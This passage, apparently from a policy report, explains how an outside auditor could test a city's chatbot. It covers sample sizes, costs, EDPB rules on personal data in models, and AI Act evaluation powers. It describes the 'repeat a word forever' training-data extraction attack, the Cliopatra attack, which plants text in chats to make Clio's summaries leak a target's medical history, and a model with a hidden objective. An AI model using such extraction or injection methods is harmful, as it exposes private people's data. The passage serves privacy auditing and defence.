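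Comparing groups requires even more answers. Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong deadline in one answer in 1,000 when the question includes a common local name, and in two in 1,000 when it includes a foreign one. The auditor would need about 23,500 answers per group to detect this difference with 80% power, according to the earlier sample-size formula.

### What the answers and the grading cost

The table uses the Claude Opus 4.7 prices given earlier and assumes 200 tokens per question and 500 per answer. It also assumes that a grading model uses 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens per answer, and that a human grader needs one minute per answer and costs €500 per eight-hour day.

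| Clean answers | Failure rate ruled out | Answers | Grading by a model | Grading by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $4 | $2 | €310 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $41 | $19 | €3,100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $405 | $188 | €31,250 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $4,050 | $1,875 | €312,500 |

Some models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers generally charge for it. If the reasoning adds 5,000 tokens per answer, 30,000 answers would cost about $4,155 instead of $405. Agents cost even more. The benchmark-checking agent mentioned earlier cost $0.60 a run, so 30,000 runs at that price would cost $18,000.

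Grading by a model is cheap enough to use on every answer, but the result is weaker if the grader overlooks failures. If it catches only 80% of failures, the auditor needs 37,500 apparently clean answers rather than 30,000. The auditor can test the grader by mixing in answers with known failures, for example 60. If the grader catches all 60, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of failures of that kind. People should then read every answer the grader rejects and a random sample of those it passes.

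### When a model itself contains personal data

Handing over a small fraud model's file may avoid sharing personal data, but a large language model can store parts of its training data in its parameters. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that it doesn't, and that authorities must decide case by case.

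Some models can never be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data from training, such as a model that imitates a particular person's voice. Any other model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

- that someone extracts that person's data directly from the model
- that someone obtains the data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident

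The test considers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A public model may therefore need to withstand more attacks than one that only a company's employees can access. A filter that blocks phone numbers in answers makes them harder to obtain through queries, but does not protect them from someone who has the model file.

The EDPB expects developers to document who tested the model, when, how and with what results. It lists attacks the tests could cover, such as getting the model to repeat training text or working out whether a given person's data were in the training set. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks included in that test. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it can find the developer in breach of the accountability principle.

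The 3/n rule can't establish anonymity by itself, because it limits the average failure rate over the auditor's questions, while the opinion's test protects each individual. A model might answer 30,000 ordinary questions without revealing personal data and still complete a private phone number when someone types the beginning of the right email. Attackers can also choose their questions and repeat them. If a particular question draws out someone's address once in 10,000 tries, an attacker who asks it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting the address. At the prices above, this would cost about $405, so a developer could hardly argue that the attack takes disproportionate effort.

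If a model isn't anonymous, an auditor who receives its file may be processing personal data, and needs a legal basis before copying it. An auditor who queries the model on the developer's servers is exposed only to what appears in the answers. If the model contains personal data, the city should also make an appropriate check that the developer didn't build it unlawfully, for instance by looking for a ruling against the developer. The auditor can ask to see that check. If the developer broke the law in training but the finished model is anonymous, the breach shouldn't make the city's use of the model unlawful.

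The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines of July 2026 develop this test by treating a model as a kind of summary of its training data. The question is then whether prompts can extract a conclusion about a particular person that depends on that person's record. If a model outputs that someone from a certain town probably likes football because most people there do, it hasn't revealed that person's data. In principle, a developer can check whether a conclusion depends on a person's record by retraining the model without that record and seeing whether it still produces the conclusion. Doing this for each person would be far too expensive with a large model.

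An attack that works on one person is enough to fail the test, but only if the attacker can tell that it worked. In one example from the EDPB's guidelines, inferring the salaries of a whole workforce doesn't count as identification because the attacker can be confident only that one salary is right and can't tell which. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that invents thousands of phone numbers and occasionally produces a real one might pass, but not if the user could check the numbers in a directory. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make such checks faster and cheaper, so a model that passes today may need another test later.

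### Testing for memorised personal data

When a test for memorised personal data succeeds, the auditor ends up with personal data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), which the opinion cites, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it sometimes began reproducing training text instead. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, and 16.9% of the outputs they examined contained memorised personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

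A memorisation test is designed to find personal details that an ordinary safety audit may produce only by accident, so the auditor should plan for them in the impact assessment. The auditor also needs an exception under Article 9 to process answers that reveal someone's health or religion. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping give developers some leeway when they collect such data incidentally and take strong measures against it. This leeway doesn't cover intentional collection, so an auditor who asks a model about named people's illnesses can't rely on it.

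The safest method uses records of invented people. The developer adds these to the training data, some once and others 10 or 100 times, and the auditor later tries to extract them from the model. This shows how easily the model memorises a record without exposing real people's data. However, the developer must help before training begins, and real records may be easier to extract than invented ones.

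For a model that already exists, volunteers can agree to let the auditor search for their own details. The auditor can also sample answers to neutral prompts and process them as follows:

1. A program on an isolated computer searches each answer for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details.
2. It replaces each detail with a label, such as "phone number", before anyone reads the answer.
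3. It turns the original detail into a fingerprint using a secret key, and the developer does the same with its training data.
4. The two sides compare fingerprints, which shows whether the model memorised the detail or made it up.
5. The auditor keeps the counts and deletes the original answers once the developer has had time to respond.

The secret key prevents anyone else from guessing the details from their fingerprints. If the developer refuses to compare the fingerprints, the auditor can search online for a small sample of the details. These searches identify real people, so the auditor should run no more of them than the error rate requires.

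Prompts that reliably extract someone's data are dangerous in themselves, so the auditor should give them to the developer through a secure channel and leave them out of the report until the developer has fixed the problem. That may take time because, as the EDPB notes, developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. They can filter the model's answers, but that doesn't protect the data in copies of the model that other people already have.

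### Invented questions and real conversations

An auditor who invents test questions can learn how a chatbot can fail, but not how often it fails in normal use. Suppose the city's chatbot gives wrong advice in 4% of answers about appeals and 0.5% of all other answers. If half the auditor's questions concern appeals, the measured error rate is 2.25%. If only 3% of real conversations concern appeals, the error rate in normal use is about 0.6%.

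Reading real conversations would solve this problem but expose a lot of personal information. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) examined ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share for research, and found identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. Users paste in whole letters and files, and the people mentioned in those letters hadn't agreed to share their information. Many conversations also covered sensitive subjects, such as drug use, that a search for names and addresses wouldn't detect.

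Developers have their own reasons to look at conversations. Under the EDPB's draft, developers who rely on its leeway for incidental special-category data must constantly monitor their systems' outputs and act when such data appear. This monitoring protects people in the training data, but it involves processing users' conversations.

#### Clio and its successors

Anthropic's Clio, released in December 2024, lets analysts study how people use the company's Claude models without reading their conversations:

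1. Claude summarises each conversation, with an instruction to leave out identifying details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few different users.
4. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any that might point to an individual.

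In a test on about 19,500 invented conversations, Clio reproduced the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. An auditor could use a list of topics and their shares to decide how many invented questions to ask about each topic. The city would run the analysis and give the auditor only this list, but the city would still be processing personal data.

Clio's filters rely largely on a language model following instructions, and none of them guarantees privacy mathematically. An attack called Cliopatra, published in 2026, exploits this. The attacker starts many conversations similar to the target's, so that Clio groups them together and the group is large enough to keep. The attacker's messages also contain text designed to make the group's description include details from the target's conversation. In tests on invented medical conversations, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographics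 and one symptom recovered the target's medical history in 39% of cases. The final check by a language model often failed to detect the leak.

A one-off study of old logs is safer from this attack than a service that publishes new results every week, because an attacker cannot add conversations to logs that have already been collected. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed a stronger remedy called Urania, which applies differential privacy to the grouping and the descriptions. This removes detail about rare topics, which may be where the worst failures occur.

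#### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A US court treated the same kind of data differently in a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, and asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations to see whether ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million, but later objected to handing over whole conversations and said that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over the 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

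The court relied on the removal of identifying details and an order restricting who could see the data. These safeguards offer some protection, but a user who writes that she is the only vet in a small town and is divorcing its mayor has identified herself without giving her name. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a dataset that mixes anonymous and identifiable records counts as personal data unless the holder treats the two parts separately.

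Checking whether the removal of identifying details worked is itself a large audit. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 conversations identified somebody, reviewers would have to read 30,000 of them without finding one identifiable person. Even at that rate, 20 million conversations could expose nearly 2,000 people.

Clio would have protected users far better, but its summaries couldn't have shown whether ChatGPT copied an article word for word, which is what the publishers needed to know. To minimise the data shared, OpenAI could instead search for passages matching the articles and hand over only those passages, with some random conversations to check the search. OpenAI did propose searching first, but the publishers had a fair reason to resist, since a search designed by the opposing side might miss evidence. Both sides would therefore need to agree on the search program.

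### What the AI Act gives outside evaluators

Filters and instructions can hide a great deal from someone who can only query a model. Goyal and colleagues mention an exercise in which a team with access to a model's parameters and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. Few outsiders are given such access on request, but the European Commission can now demand it.

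The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Its power to evaluate them took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. The Commission's *Article 92*, an annotated copy of the same provision of the AI Act, sets out two grounds for an evaluation. The Office may check whether a provider is complying with the Act if the information it has requested isn't enough. It may also investigate EU-level risks from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can fine a provider that refuses access.

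The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Depending on the evaluation's aims, the Commission can demand the model's parameters, its source code and everything the provider's own employees can use. It can set a minimum connection speed, which prevents a provider from drastically slowing 30,000 queries. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. The outside researchers who investigated the OpenAI agents had none of these powers.

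These powers belong to the Commission, so an auditor benefits only if the Commission appoints it. Experts can answer a public call or join a standing list, and the Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The panel has 60 experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). When judging independence, the Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but such contracts don't automatically exclude the expert. A strict approach would rule out many of the most experienced people, because model developers are the main customers for this work.

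The other route is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few providers with the most advanced models. Under it, signatories must test their models and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions, which apply if the provider has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one or couldn't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

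Evaluators should get adequate access to the model, which may include its internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. That version is especially useful for memorisation tests because it may lack the filters that hide memorised data. It is also likely to produce more personal data, so evaluators should start the redaction program before the first query.

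The exception for providers that cannot find an outside evaluator could become a loophole. If a provider offers two days of access and demands a veto over publication, every suitable evaluator may refuse. Under the European Commission's code, a provider without an outside evaluator must justify this in its report to the AI Office. The provider publishes only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office should therefore ask which terms the provider offered and who turned them down. It has been working with experts on requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications, and these requirements could also set the minimum terms that providers must offer.

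Both routes concern the underlying model and its provider, so neither covers an audit of the city's chatbot. The code also deals with large-scale risks rather than errors such as a wrong deadline for a benefit appeal. The auditor still needs an agreement with the city, which should also check that its contract with the developer permits testing. Otherwise, the developer could end the audit by blocking the auditor's account for sending thousands of odd questions.
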